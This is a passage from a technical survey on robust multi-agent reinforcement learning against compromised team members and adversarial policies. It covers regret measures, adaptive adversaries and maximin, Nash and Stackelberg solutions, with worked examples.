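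The guarantee concerns *regret*, the amount by which the agent's total return falls short of what the best single policy would have earned against the same attacks. With $n$ stored policies, $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret per episode is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{n\log n}{K}}$$

With five policies, the bound falls to a tenth of the maximum return after about 3,200 episodes. In tests on simulated walking and running robots, the agent identified the best of its five policies within 800 episodes, which is still a long time if a team is losing most of them.

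The value of low regret depends on how the attacker behaves. In the earlier example, each of the two policies returned 9 in one scenario and 0 in the other. If the attacker takes the same member in every episode, the defenders learn which policy to use and their average return approaches 9. If it picks one of the two scenarios at random each time, either policy averages 4.5, and low regret guarantees no more than that.

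A small store of policies may also lack a good response to some attack. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and $H$ steps in which every store of fewer than $2^H$ policies falls at least ¼ short of the best possible return against some attacker. With 20 steps, avoiding that shortfall requires more than a million policies. They also prove that no algorithm's regret against the best of all possible policies can always grow more slowly than the number of episodes while staying polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps.

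The robot tasks were much easier than these constructions, and three or fewer policies were enough to outperform the comparison methods. With five policies, the simulated two-legged walker scored an average of 5,803 under the strongest attack tested, compared with 2,722 for the best competitor. Without an attack, the averages were 6,319 and 4,178. Training took about twice as long.

Unlike a single agent, a decentralised team would need all its members to switch to the same policy at the same time. They would have to coordinate through either a message or a shared source of random numbers, and a compromised member would have access to both.

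### Learning during the attack

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) lets the team learn new policies after deployment. A central planner chooses a joint action for all members. An unknown group of compromised members, the same in every episode, sees the joint action and replaces its own part of it. The planner observes the state and the reward, but not who is compromised or which actions the members actually took. Both sides are stronger than in the action-adversarial Dec-POMDP, because the attacker sees the defenders' current actions before choosing its own and a single planner acts for the whole team.

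Let $W(\pi_k)$ be the worst-case return of the policy deployed in episode $k$, and $v^*$ the highest worst-case return that any policy can achieve. The *security regret* adds up the shortfalls $v^*-W(\pi_k)$. It judges each policy as a frozen policy, by the most harmful attack possible against it, even if the attacker did something milder. If $m_k$ is the expected return under the attack that actually took place, then

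$$\sum_k\big(v^*-W(\pi_k)\big)=\sum_k\big(v^*-m_k\big)+\sum_k\big(m_k-W(\pi_k)\big)$$

The last sum, the *response gap*, measures how much damage the attacker could have done but didn't, which the planner cannot observe. Suppose the team can go left or right and earns 1 either way while the compromised member cooperates. That member could sabotage the left route in one world and the right route in another. While it cooperates, the planner gets the same feedback in both worlds, so in at least one of them the planner will choose the vulnerable route at least half the time on average. Sun and Wang prove that every learning algorithm faces a pair of problems like this, with an expected security regret of at least $K/2$ in one of them.

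Their own algorithm's expected security regret is at most the expected response gap plus a term of order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. If the attacker always chooses the most damaging response, the response gap is zero and the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

The guarantee is far from practical. Ten members with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions. Even for two members with two actions each, ten states and ten steps, the theorem's constants make its bound better than the trivial $HK$ only after more than 80 billion episodes. Such constants are often very loose, so learning might be much faster in practice. The algorithm also assumes access to an optimisation routine, and Sun and Wang do not show that this routine runs in polynomial time.

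Defenders that keep learning can still count as a fixed policy. If the attacker knows their initial weights and update rule, it can treat the whole deployment as one long episode and the current weights as part of the defenders' memory. The reduction then applies as before, although the extended state becomes enormous. For example, the attacker could behave well for many episodes until the team relies on a vulnerable route, and then sabotage that route. The assumption of fixed defenders rules out changes that don't follow from a known rule, such as engineers replacing the policy after an incident.

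## What makes an adversary non-oblivious

In research on robust teams, a *non-oblivious* adversary is one that bases its behaviour on the team's past. For example, it might behave well until the team relies on a vulnerable route. The term comes from online learning, the study of programs that make decisions round after round and learn from the results. The adversary in robust multi-agent work usually trains against a team that has stopped learning, whereas in online learning it reacts to a player that is still learning.

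### Two ways to measure regret

In each round $t$ of an online learning problem, a player chooses an action $X_t$ and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, have the adversary prepare all its loss functions before the first round. This doesn't weaken the adversary, because each function $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ can depend on all the player's actions so far. An adversary is *oblivious* if $f_t$ depends only on the current action $x_t$, and *adaptive* if it faces no such restriction. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, use "nonoblivious" to mean adaptive.

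Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two roads each day. Floods that close a road on fixed dates are oblivious, no matter how bad those dates are for the robot, whereas a saboteur who blocks whichever road the robot took the day before is adaptive.

Regret here is the player's total loss minus that of some alternative. *External regret* compares the player with the best single action $y$ but leaves the adversary's reactions as they were:

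$$\max_{y}\;\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},X_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\right]$$

The switching defence of Liu and colleagues keeps this kind of regret low. *Policy regret* replaces the past as well, so that the adversary reacts to $y$ from the start:

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right]-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

External regret and policy regret are equal against an oblivious adversary but differ against the saboteur. Suppose the robot takes the left road for 100 days and loses 1 whenits road is blocked. It loses 99 in total, since the road is open only on the first day. Its external regret is 99, because the right road was open on every day the left was blocked. Its policy regret is 0, because the saboteur would have blocked the right road instead if the robot had always taken it.

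External regret can also be low when the player does badly. Arora and colleagues imagine an algorithm that finds an action that makes the adversary impose the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the player does. The player then loses as much as every alternative it is compared with, so its external regret stops growing. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that external regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary is adaptive.

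### An adversary that never forgives

Policy regret is the better measure, but no algorithm can keep it low against every adaptive adversary. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary* (Dinh, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) gives a short counterexample. The adversary secretly picks one action. If the agent's first action matches it, the adversary sets all later losses to 0. Otherwise, it sets them all to 1.

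An agent with ten possible first actions takes at least one of them with a probability of 0.1 or less. If that is the secret action, the agent suffers the full loss forever with a probability of at least 0.9, whatever it learns later. A fixed policy that starts with the secret action would have lost nothing, so the agent's expected policy regret grows by at least 0.9 per round. The agent therefore cannot achieve *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average per round falls towards zero.

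Arora and colleagues had proved the same for problems without states, using an adversary that punishes the player in every later round if the player's first action was a particular one. The player's external regret is zero because, after the first round, all actions give the same loss.

Both adversaries need unlimited memory, and Arora and colleagues restore sublinear policy regret by limiting that memory. Suppose the adversary remembers only the last $m$ rounds before the current one. The player can then repeat one action for a batch of rounds and learn only from the average loss over the batch. At most the first $m$ rounds of each batch reflect what the player did in earlier batches. Longer batches reduce this distortion but leave the player fewer decisions to learn from. In the standard problem with finitely many actions, the best batch length gives a policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ over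 $T$ rounds.

### An adversary that also learns

Dinh and colleagues cannot use this method, because their adversary may have unlimited memory. They instead restrict its behaviour by assuming that it follows an algorithm with sublinear external regret. Over many rounds, it must inflict on average almost as much loss as the best fixed loss function would have inflicted on the same sequence of agent policies. The unforgiving adversary violates this assumption because, after a lucky first action by the agent, it inflicts no loss in any later round, although it could have inflicted a loss of 1 in each.

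The agent uses an existing algorithm, MDP-Expert, which runs a separate learner in every state. Each learner gradually shifts probability towards the actions that have done well in its state. Dinh and colleagues prove that the agent's policy regret against any fixed policy $\pi$ is then

$$R_T(\pi)=O\left(\sqrt{T\log L}+\tau^2\sqrt{T\log|A|}\right)$$

where:

- $T$ is the number of rounds;
- $L$ is the number of basic loss functions, which the adversary can mix in any proportions;
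- $|A|$ is the number of actions the agent can take in a state;
- $\tau$ is the mixing time, which measures how long the environment takes to forget its starting state. The difference between any two starting distributions shrinks at least by the factor $e^{-1/\tau}$ at each step;
- $O$ hides a constant that does not depend on these quantities.

The proof uses the value of the game, $v$, which is the average loss when the agent and the adversary both play optimally. The agent's learning keeps its total loss from rising much above $Tv$, and the adversary's learning keeps the total loss of any fixed policy from falling much below $Tv$. The agent therefore cannot do much worse than the best fixed policy would have done.

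If losses follow the long-run frequencies of the states, the bound has explicit constants:

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\log L}{2}}+3\tau\sqrt{\frac{T\log|A|}{2}}$$

With 100 loss functions, five actions and a mixing time of 10, this allows an average regret of about 0.28 per round after 10,000 rounds and about 0.03 after a million.

The results depend heavily on their assumptions. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, remark that an adversary with no external regret effectively turns the problem back into one of external regret. Dinh and colleagues also let the agent see the whole loss function after each round. Their adversary changes only the losses, whereas a captured robot also changes what happens next, for example by blocking a doorway.

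### How the meaning shifted

*Adversarial Policies*, the 2019 study by Gleave and colleagues, trains an attacker against a frozen victim and does not need regret terminology. In their Bayesian-game paper, Li and colleagues cite both this study and Dinh and colleagues, and treat "adversarial policy" and "non-oblivious adversary" as names for the same attack. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* combines the terms as "non-oblivious adversarial policies".

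In both papers, the adversary trains against the frozen team before the test. It is non-oblivious because its policy depends on the team it trained against.

A perfect version of this adversary, which always plays a best response to the team's current policy, could count as oblivious under the 2012 definition. If each episode is a round and the team's whole policy is its action, the team's expected loss depends only on its current policy and not on any earlier one. Nguyen-Tang and Arora describe the same behaviour by the policy the adversary plays, which changes with the team's current policy, so they give the adversary a memory of one policy. Li and colleagues once write "worst-case oblivious adversary" where they clearly mean the non-oblivious one. When a robustness paper uses either term, checking what the adversary trained against is safer than relying on the label.

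### What carries over to a frozen team

Dinh and colleagues connect the two meanings with a lemma that an adversary with no external regret converges to a best response if the agent keeps the same policy. With 100 basic loss functions, the average loss it inflicts over 10,000 rounds is within about 0.015 of the most that any loss function could inflict. So an adversary that learns against a frozen team, which it can treat as part of its environment, approaches the best response from which robustness researchers want to start their test.

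Policy regret still makes sense for a frozen team, but it becomes very simple. As before, $W(\pi)$ is the team's worst-case return and $v^*$ the highest one achievable. Against an adversary that always plays a best response, the policy regret after $T$ episodes is

$$T\,\big(v^*-W(\pi)\big)$$

A fixed team whose worst-case return is 2 below the best possible has a policy regret of 200 after 100 episodes and 20,000 after 10,000. The bounds of order $\sqrt T$ do not apply to it, because they hold only for a learner that updates its policy between rounds. A fixed team can avoid growing regret only if its designers found a policy with the highest worst-case return before deployment. A robustness paper can therefore cite Dinh and colleagues to justify its choice of adversary at most, not to claim a guarantee for the trained team.

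The argument against external regret does carry over, and it affects how researchers should compare teams. If an adversary trained against team A reduces A's return to 5 but reduces team B's only to 9, B is not necessarily more robust, because an adversary trained against B might reduce its return to 3. Using one fixed adversary for both teams repeats the mistake of external regret, which ignores how the adversary would have reacted to the alternative. Li and colleagues avoid this by training new adversaries against each method's team. *Adversarial Policies* shows the risk in practice. Victims retrained against one adversary learned to resist it, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that beat them.

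### Adapting between episodes and reacting within one

An adversary can respond to the defenders on two time scales. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, gives each its own symbol. Before episode $t$, the adversary chooses a policy

$$g^t=R\big(\pi^{t-m+1},\dots,\pi^t\big)$$

where $\pi^t$ is the learner's policy in episode $t$, and the fixed rule $R$ takes the last $m$ policies as input, including the current one. During the episode, $g^t$ selects actions based on what the adversary has observed and done since the episode began. The rule $R$ covers adaptation between episodes, while $g^t$ covers reactions within one.

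Once the learner has used the same policy for $m$ consecutive episodes, all the inputs to $R$ are equal and the adversary's policy stops changing. A frozen team resembles one of the repeated batches of Arora and colleagues, except that the batch never ends. The adversary can still react within each episode. For example, a captured marine could walk away as long as the others follow it, and turn back once they stop.

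Unless the defenders keep a record of earlier episodes, an adversary that already plays a best response gains nothing by adapting between episodes, because it faces the same defenders each time. An adversary with a weaker attack could improve during the test. If experimenters stop its training too early, they underestimate the harm a persistent attacker could do.

For teams that do keep learning, how the adversary adapts between episodes determines whether learning is feasible. Nguyen-Tang and Arora study fully observed games in which the adversary's actions also affect the transitions. Even if the adversary responds only to the team's current policy and always by the same rule, policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes $T$ until $T is comparable to the number of deterministic policies. With two actions, four states and five steps, there are about a million such policies.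 They obtain policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ by requiring the adversary to respond similarly to similar policies. Arora reaches the same rate when players see only part of the state, assuming that the adversary's response satisfies a smoothness condition and that observations reveal enough about the environment.

A best response generally violates such a smoothness condition. A saboteur who knows that the robot takes the left road with probability 0.51 blocks that road, but switches to the right road if the probability drops to 0.49. In fully observed games, a learner can still handle purely hostile adversaries, because the comparison then reduces to the value of the game, as Nguyen-Tang and Arora show, and an existing algorithm approaches this value with regret of order $\sqrt T$.

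### What the adversary knows about the team

Adversaries in robustness tests differ in how much they know about the frozen team. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, separate an attacker's knowledge from its objective and from its capabilities, meaning the things it can manipulate. With the objective and capabilities held constant, the common test adversaries form a ranking:

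| Adversary | Knowledge of the frozen team | Did it train against this team? | Can it react within an episode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random failure | None | No | No |
| Policy transferred from another victim | How a different team behaves on the same task | No | Yes |
| Policy trained with query access | How this team acts in as many trial episodes as the attacker can run | Yes | Yes |
| Attack using the parameters | The team's network and its weights | Yes | Yes |

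To simulate random failure, Li and colleagues let one agent choose its actions uniformly at random. This is a reasonable model of some broken hardware, but random actions rarely expose a weakness that takes a sequence of well-chosen actions to exploit.

A transferred attack trains an adversary against a team produced by one algorithm and uses it unchanged against teams produced by others. An attacker without access to the real team might do this with a copy of the simulator. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) studied a similar attacker for single agents playing Atari games. That attacker had the training environment but not the target network's random starting weights, and it might not know which learning algorithm produced the target. A transferred adversary can react to what it sees during an episode, but its policy does not depend on the team under attack, so it is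 oblivious in the sense that matters for robustness tests.

Query access makes the adversary non-oblivious. In *Adversarial Policies*, the attacker can observe an unlimited number of the victim's actions but not the victim's weights or activations. Zheng and colleagues also withhold the rewards used to train the victim, because a deployed system no longer needs them. Their attacker must use a simpler signal, such as whether the victim completed its task. The adversaries in the two papers on robust teams train on the negative of the team's reward, which is more information than Zheng and colleagues would allow. This makes sense for designers who want to find the worst case, but an outside attacker may not have access to that reward.

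Attackers can also query the victim to train a *surrogate*, a copy that imitates the victim's behaviour. They then analyse the surrogate as if it had the victim's weights. Zheng and colleagues report that an earlier method of this kind improved the attack's success rate only slightly.

An attacker that knows the defenders' parameters cannot push the team's return lower than an attacker with unlimited queries could. The return depends on how the defenders behave, which an attacker can in principle learn from enough trial episodes. Knowing the parameters helps the attacker find a strong attack sooner, for example by calculating which observations would change a defender's action. The parameters do not reveal the random draws of a randomised policy. If the attacker also obtains the state of the random number generator, it can predict the draws, and the defenders lose the protection of randomising.

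More knowledge can only improve the best attack available, but training does not always find that attack. If direct training gets stuck, a transferred policy may do more damage than the directly trained one. Li and colleagues also note that in a small matrix game, deterministic strategies sometimes, by chance, gave a team a higher reward under attack.

The ranking covers what the adversary learns about the team before the attack, but not what it can see during an episode. Zheng and colleagues let their attacker observe the environment's current state, whereas a compromised member in the action-adversarial Dec-POMDP has only its own history.

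## Maximin, Nash and Stackelberg solutions

An adversary that trains against a frozen team can learn all of the team's habits, so designers need a policy that still does well once the adversary knows it. Game theory defines the best such policy in several ways, which are easiest to compare if one controller runs all the defenders and draws random numbers for them, so that the game has only two players. Defenders who cannot share random numbers often cannot guarantee as high a payoff.

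In one simple game, a defender and an adversary each choose the left or right door once, and the defender scores 1 if they choose different doors and 0 otherwise. If the adversary knows that the defender will go left, it goes left too, and the defender scores 0. If the defender chooses by tossing a fair coin and the adversary cannot see the result, the defender scores ½ on average whatever the adversary does. If the defender sees the adversary's choice first, it takes the other door and scores 1.

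### Who commits first

Let $V(\pi,\alpha)$ be the team's expected return when the defenders use policy $\pi$ and the adversary uses $\alpha$. The *maximin policy* is the defenders' policy with the highest worst-case return. That return is the *maximin value*:

$$\underline v=\max_\pi\min_\alpha V(\pi,\alpha)$$

Here the defenders commit first and the adversary responds. If the adversary has to commit first, the lowest return it can hold the defenders to is the *minimax value*:

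$$\overline v=\min_\alpha\max_\pi V(\pi,\alpha)$$

The maximin value never exceeds the minimax value, because for any pair of policies

$$\min_{\alpha'}V(\pi,\alpha')\le V(\pi,\alpha)\le\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\alpha)$$

This holds even for the $\pi$ that maximizes the left side and the $\alpha$ that minimizes the right side. In the door game with deterministic choices, the maximin value is 0 and the minimax value is 1.

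A *saddle point* is a pair $(\pi^*,\alpha^*)$ from which neither side can gain by changing its policy alone:

$$V(\pi,\alpha^*)\le V(\pi^*,\alpha^*)\le V(\pi^*,\alpha)\quad\text{for all }\pi,\alpha$$

In a zero-sum game, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium. The deterministic door game has none, because whichever doors the players pick, one player would rather switch.

In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and plays a best response. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) defines the leader's value for games in which the players' interests may partly coincide. If the follower has several best responses, the definition assumes the follower plays the one the leader prefers. In a zero-sum game the choice doesn't matter, because all the follower's best responses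 give the leader the same payoff. The leader's best commitment is then the maximin policy by definition.

### Why the order stops mattering

A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over deterministic policies. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that the maximin and minimax values of a finite zero-sum game are equal if both players can use any mixed strategy.

A short proof uses regret. Suppose the players repeat the game $T$ times. In round $t$ the defender uses a mixed strategy $\pi_t$, chosen by a learning algorithm whose external regret $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$. The adversary answers with a best response $\alpha_t$, so the defender's expected return in any round is at most $\underline v$. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the mixed strategy that picks one of the adversary's $T$ responses at random. Low regret means that the defender did almost as well as the best fixed policy would have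 done against those same responses, so

$$\underline v\;\ge\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}V(\pi_t,\alpha_t)\;\ge\;\max_\pi V(\pi,\bar\alpha)-\frac{R_T}{T}\;\ge\;\overline v-\frac{R_T}{T}$$

The last term vanishes as $T$ grows, which leaves $\underline v\ge\overline v$. Since $\underline v$ cannot exceed $\overline v$, the two are equal. The proof works only if the adversary can use the mixture $\bar\alpha$. The defender needs mixed strategies too, because an adversary could predict a deterministic learner in every round.

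The common value $v$ is the *value of the game*. If $\pi^*$ is a maximin policy and $\alpha^*$ is the adversary's best commitment, then

$$v=\min_\alpha V(\pi^*,\alpha)\le V(\pi^*,\alpha^*)\le\max_\pi V(\pi,\alpha^*)=v$$

so the pair is a saddle point. Conversely, at any saddle point the defenders' policy guarantees the return $V(\pi^*,\alpha^*)$ and the adversary's policy prevents them from getting more, so the defenders' policy is maximin. The maximin, Nash and Stackelberg policies of the defenders are therefore the same. In the door game, all three are the fair coin.

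The theorem also covers finite games with many steps. Each deterministic policy, which is a complete plan for every possible history, counts as one row or column of an enormous table. For *stochastic games*, in which both players see the state, Lloyd Shapley found a way to avoid this table in 1953. His method starts from an estimate $V(s')$ of the value of every state. For each state $s$, it builds a small table whose entry for the actions $a$ and $b$ is

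$$r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,b,s')\,V(s')$$

and takes the value of that table as the new estimate for $s$. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge to the true values. Both players can then play optimally by using the best mixture for the current state's table. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, cite a 1970 extension to continuous actions.

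Defenders and captured robots usually see only part of the state. Shapley's method doesn't apply in that case, but von Neumann's theorem still applies to the game's enormous payoff table.

### One draw per episode or one per step

In a ten-step version of the door game, the players can see each other's past choices. If the defender tosses a coin at each step, it scores 5 on average against any adversary. The defender cannot guarantee a higher average, because an adversary that also tosses coins holds it to 5.

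Suppose instead that the defender secretly draws one of two policies, "always left" or "always right", before the first step. The adversary has to guess at the first step, so the defender scores 0.5 on average. The first move reveals the policy, so the adversary copies it for the remaining nine steps, and the defender's guaranteed total is only 0.5.

The problem is that there are too few policies to draw from. The defender could toss all ten coins in advance and write down the results, which amounts to drawing one of 1,024 deterministic policies, and would still guarantee 5. A secret draw from $N$ deterministic policies guarantees at most

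$$\tfrac12\log_2 N$$

in this game. The adversary can keep track of which policies fit the defender's moves so far and guess the door that they make more likely. If its guess is wrong with probability $q$, seeing the defender's move reveals at least $2q$ bits about the draw on average, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The draw contains at most $\log_2N$ bits in total. With five policies, the number that Liu and colleagues stored in their switching defence, the guarantee would be at most about 1.2 out of 10.

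A captured robot can often watch its teammates, so choosing from a small set of frozen policies is a poor substitute for one policy that keeps randomising. If the adversary could not observe the defender's moves, secretly choosing between two constant policies at random would also guarantee 5.

### When a robust policy has to be random

Tessler and colleagues compare two ways an adversary can interfere with a single agent's actions. In the first, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $p$ at each step. They prove that the agent then has a deterministic optimal policy, and that the maximin and minimax values are equal even if both sides use only deterministic policies.

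The reason is that only one of the two actions takes effect. Let $q(a)$ be the expected return after action $a$ in the current state. If the agent intends $a$ and the adversary intends $b$, the expected return is

$$(1-p)\,q(a)+p\,q(b)$$

The agent's best action is the same whatever $b$ is, so the agent gains nothing by hiding its choice. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) uses the same model for episodes of fixed length.

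In the second kind of interference, the two actions blend into $(1-p)a+pb$. Tessler and colleagues prove that the best policy may then have to be random. For example, suppose both players choose numbers between −1 and 1, $p=½$, and the reward is the square of the blended action. The adversary can cancel any known $a$ by choosing $b=-a$, so a deterministic agent can be held to a reward of 0. An agent that picks 1 or −1 by coin toss earns $(1+b^2)/4$ on average, which is at least ¼.

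A compromised teammate is more like the second case, because its action and the defenders' actions take effect together. This remains true if the adversary controls the teammate only some of the time. If it overrides member $i$ with probability $p$ while the others act normally, the expected return is

$$(1-p)\,Q(a_i,a_{-i})+p\,Q(b,a_{-i})$$

The best $a_{-i}$ in the second term can depend on $b$, so the other members may need to randomise. The deterministic result holds for a team only if the adversary overrides all members' actions at once.

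In tests on simulated robots, both forms of training beat ordinary training in most tasks, even without any disturbance. Tessler and colleagues discuss one exception, balancing a pendulum, where the override version did worse than ordinary training. They trained only deterministic networks, although they had proved that these can be suboptimal against blended actions. In theory, switching the order of optimisation should not matter in the override game, but giving the adversary more training steps made the agent worse. They suggest that the agent may have received too few updates, or that the faster adversary made training settle on a poor solution sooner.

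### Neural policies and local solutions

The minimax theorem assumes that players can mix their policies freely, which neural networks often cannot do. MADDPG's networks choose actions deterministically, so in the door game their maximin value is 0 and their minimax value is 1. A network that outputs probabilities can randomize at each step, but without memory it cannot make one secret random choice and follow it for ten steps. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't usually produce a policy that follows each of them half the time. The set of available policies is not *convex*, meaning that it can contain two policies without containing their mixtures. The mixture $\bar\alpha$ in the proof may then be unavailable, and the order of play can matter.

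Networks that could represent every randomised policy would restore the equality. Finding the best weights would still be hard, because the return can have many local maxima and minima as a function of the weights.

*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) includes an example with the payoff $\sin(x+y)$, where we can take the defender to choose the angle $x$ to maximize the payoff and the adversary to choose $y$ to minimize it. The adversary can always bring the payoff down to −1 if the defender commits first, but the defender gets 1 if the adversary commits first. No pair of angles is even a local Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by a small change. A Stackelberg solution does exist, as it does whenever the payoff is continuous and the choice sets are compact.

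Finding a global solution of either kind is NP-hard in general, so Jin and colleagues define a local version of the Stackelberg solution, the *local minimax point*. The first player cannot gain by a small change once the second player has made its own best small adjustment. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) describes the first player at such a point as doing robust optimisation on an infinitesimal scale. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but the reverse is not true. With signs reversed so that the first player maximises, one of their examples becomes

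$$x^2-5xy+y^2$$

At $x=y=0$ the return is 0. If the defender moves to $x=0.1$ and the adversary stays at $y=0$, the return rises to 0.01, so $(0,0)$ is not a Nash equilibrium. But if the adversary responds with $y=0.25$, the return falls to −0.0525. A defender that must commit first should therefore stay at $x=0$.

*Gradient descent ascent* is the standard way to search for such solutions. Each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most improves its own payoff. In this example, with very small steps, training settles at 0 only if the adversary's steps are larger than the defender's. If the steps are equal, the players circle the solution indefinitely. Jin and colleagues prove that as the second player's steps become much larger than the first's, the stable end points of training are exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. At a fixed ratio of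 step sizes, training can also settle at points that are not local solutions for either order of play.

A local solution can be far from the best commitment. Another of their functions, again with its sign reversed, is

$$\cos y-0.2\,xy$$

Let the defender choose $x$ between −1 and 1 and the adversary choose $y$ between −2π and 2π. The defender's best commitment is $x=0$, where two attacks, $y=\pi$ and $y=-\pi$, both reduce the return to −1. Suppose training starts there with the adversary at $y=\pi$. The gradient pushes the defender towards −1 because that weakens the current attack. If the adversary also moves only by small steps, the players end up near $x=-1$ and $y=2.94$, with a return of about −0.39. Training has raised the return against this adversary but lowered the defender's worst-case return from −1 to about −1.65, which a new adversary could reach by searching the whole range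 and finding $y\approx-3.34$.

### Why frozen defenders are leaders

Fixed defenders have to commit first, because the adversary trains after their weights are fixed. Jin and colleagues describe the adversarial training of image classifiers in the same way, with one player picking a classifier and the other then looking for noise that defeats it. Fixed defenders are therefore Stackelberg leaders, and their designers should look for a maximin policy, even when the available policies have no Nash equilibrium. If there is an equilibrium, the designers lose nothing by looking for a maximin policy, because the defenders' policy in any Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is maximin.

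It is still reasonable to speak of Nash equilibrium when both sides can use all mixed strategies, because the defenders' maximin policy is then also a Nash equilibrium policy. Pinto and colleagues rely on this when they cite earlier work to equate the maximin, minimax and Nash values of their game between a walker and an adversary. But they then train two networks in turn, and the theorem they rely on does not show that the values remain equal for the policies those networks can represent.

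Training also looks more like a game without a leader, since both sides keep changing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes exact correspondences between games and reinforcement learning from analogies. Treating the other agents as part of a learning agent's environment is exact if they are frozen, but only an analogy if they are learning too. Defenders in training therefore face a changing problem, unlike the final adversary, whose problem is fixed. The paper also pairs the maximin value with robust control, which is consistent with the origins of the leader's problem.

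The most practical reason is that the adversary's side of the equilibrium bounds how much the defenders can still improve. For any adversarial policy $\alpha$, the defenders cannot guarantee more than $\max_\pi V(\pi,\alpha)$. In the door game, an adversary that tosses a fair coin limits every defender to a return of ½, so a defender with a worst-case return of 0.45 is at most 0.05 below the best possible guarantee. This gap cannot be bounded from the worst-case return alone. For neural policies, the bound still holds but can be loose if the maximin and minimax values differ.

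A policy can do well against an equilibrium adversary and still have a poor worst-case return. "Always left" also scores ½ against the adversary's fair coin, so it is a best response, but its worst-case return is 0. Training a team until it can no longer improve against an equilibrium adversary may produce such a policy, so designers still need to test the frozen team against a new adversary.

### Attacks on observations

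In an ordinary stochastic game, one policy can be best from every starting state, because players see the state and can choose how to act in each one separately. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han et al., 2022) shows that such a policy may not exist when an adversary falsifies what the agents see.

In their example, two agents each press one of two buttons. In state 1 the team earns 1 for pressing the same button, and in state 2 it earns 1 for pressing different buttons. Pressing the same button switches the state, and pressing different buttons keeps it. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step is worth 100. The adversary can show each agent either state. These are the worst-case returns of three policies:

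| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always press different buttons | 0 | 100 |
| Always press the same button | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Each agent tosses a fair coin | 50 | 50 |

To guarantee 100 from state 2, the agents must press different buttons whatever they see. They then earn nothing from state 1, where the other two policies do much better, so no policy is best from both states.

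Han and colleagues also conclude that there may be no Nash equilibrium that holds at every starting state, but their example is faulty. They change the game so that it stays in state 1 when both agents press the same button there, and they assume that an equilibrium must earn the full 100 from each state. But if both agents choose their buttons by tossing fair coins, neither can change the chance of a match by deviating alone, and false observations have no effect. This is an equilibrium by the paper's definition, although it is worth only 50.

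A simpler game shows that the conclusion itself is correct. Suppose one agent earns 1 per step for going left in state L and for going right in state R, and the state never changes. The agent acts only on the state it is currently shown, and the adversary can show it either one. If a pair of strategies is an equilibrium from both starting states, the agent must go left whenever it is shown a state that the adversary's strategy might show in L, and right whenever it is shown one that the strategy might show in R. This is possible only if the adversary shows different states in L and R. The agent then earns the maximum, and the adversary would do better to swap what it shows. So no pair of strategies is an equilibrium from both starting states.

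A maximin policy does survive if designers average over the starting states:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{s_0}\Big[\min_\chi V_{\pi,\chi}(s_0)\Big]$$

where $\chi$ is the adversary's rule for falsifying observations. Han and colleagues prove that such a policy exists when states and actions are finite. The average worst-case return is a continuous function of the policy, and the set of policies is compact, so the function has a maximum. This is essentially the argument that guarantees a Stackelberg solution. In the button game, if every episode starts in state 2, the best policy is always to press different buttons. If the two starts are equally likely, all three policies in the table average 50.

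Their training method, RMA3C, searches for this policy by gradient descent ascent. Han and colleagues tested it and three older methods against a trained adversary in a task where three agents have to cover three landmarks. RMA3C's average reward was −401, compared with −516 for M3DDPG, −538 for MADDPG and −572 for MAPPO, another standard method. The older methods had also trained under this adversary, but the adversary had learned alongside RMA3C's agents, so the scores do not show each team's worst case.

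## Teams whose members randomise independently

The minimax theorem treats the defenders as one player who can mix joint plans in any proportions. A deployed team usually cannot do this, because its members act on separate histories and draw their own random numbers. Designers can choose all the members' probabilities together during training, but they cannot make independent draws match.

Suppose two defenders each choose A or B. If both see the same coin toss, they can play AA half the time and BB half the time. If each tosses its own coin, they play AA, AB, BA and BB a quarter of the time each. Defenders who randomise independently cannot mix AA and BB without sometimes playing AB and BA, so the set of available joint strategies is not convex and the minimax theorem no longer applies.

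### Two defenders against one adversary

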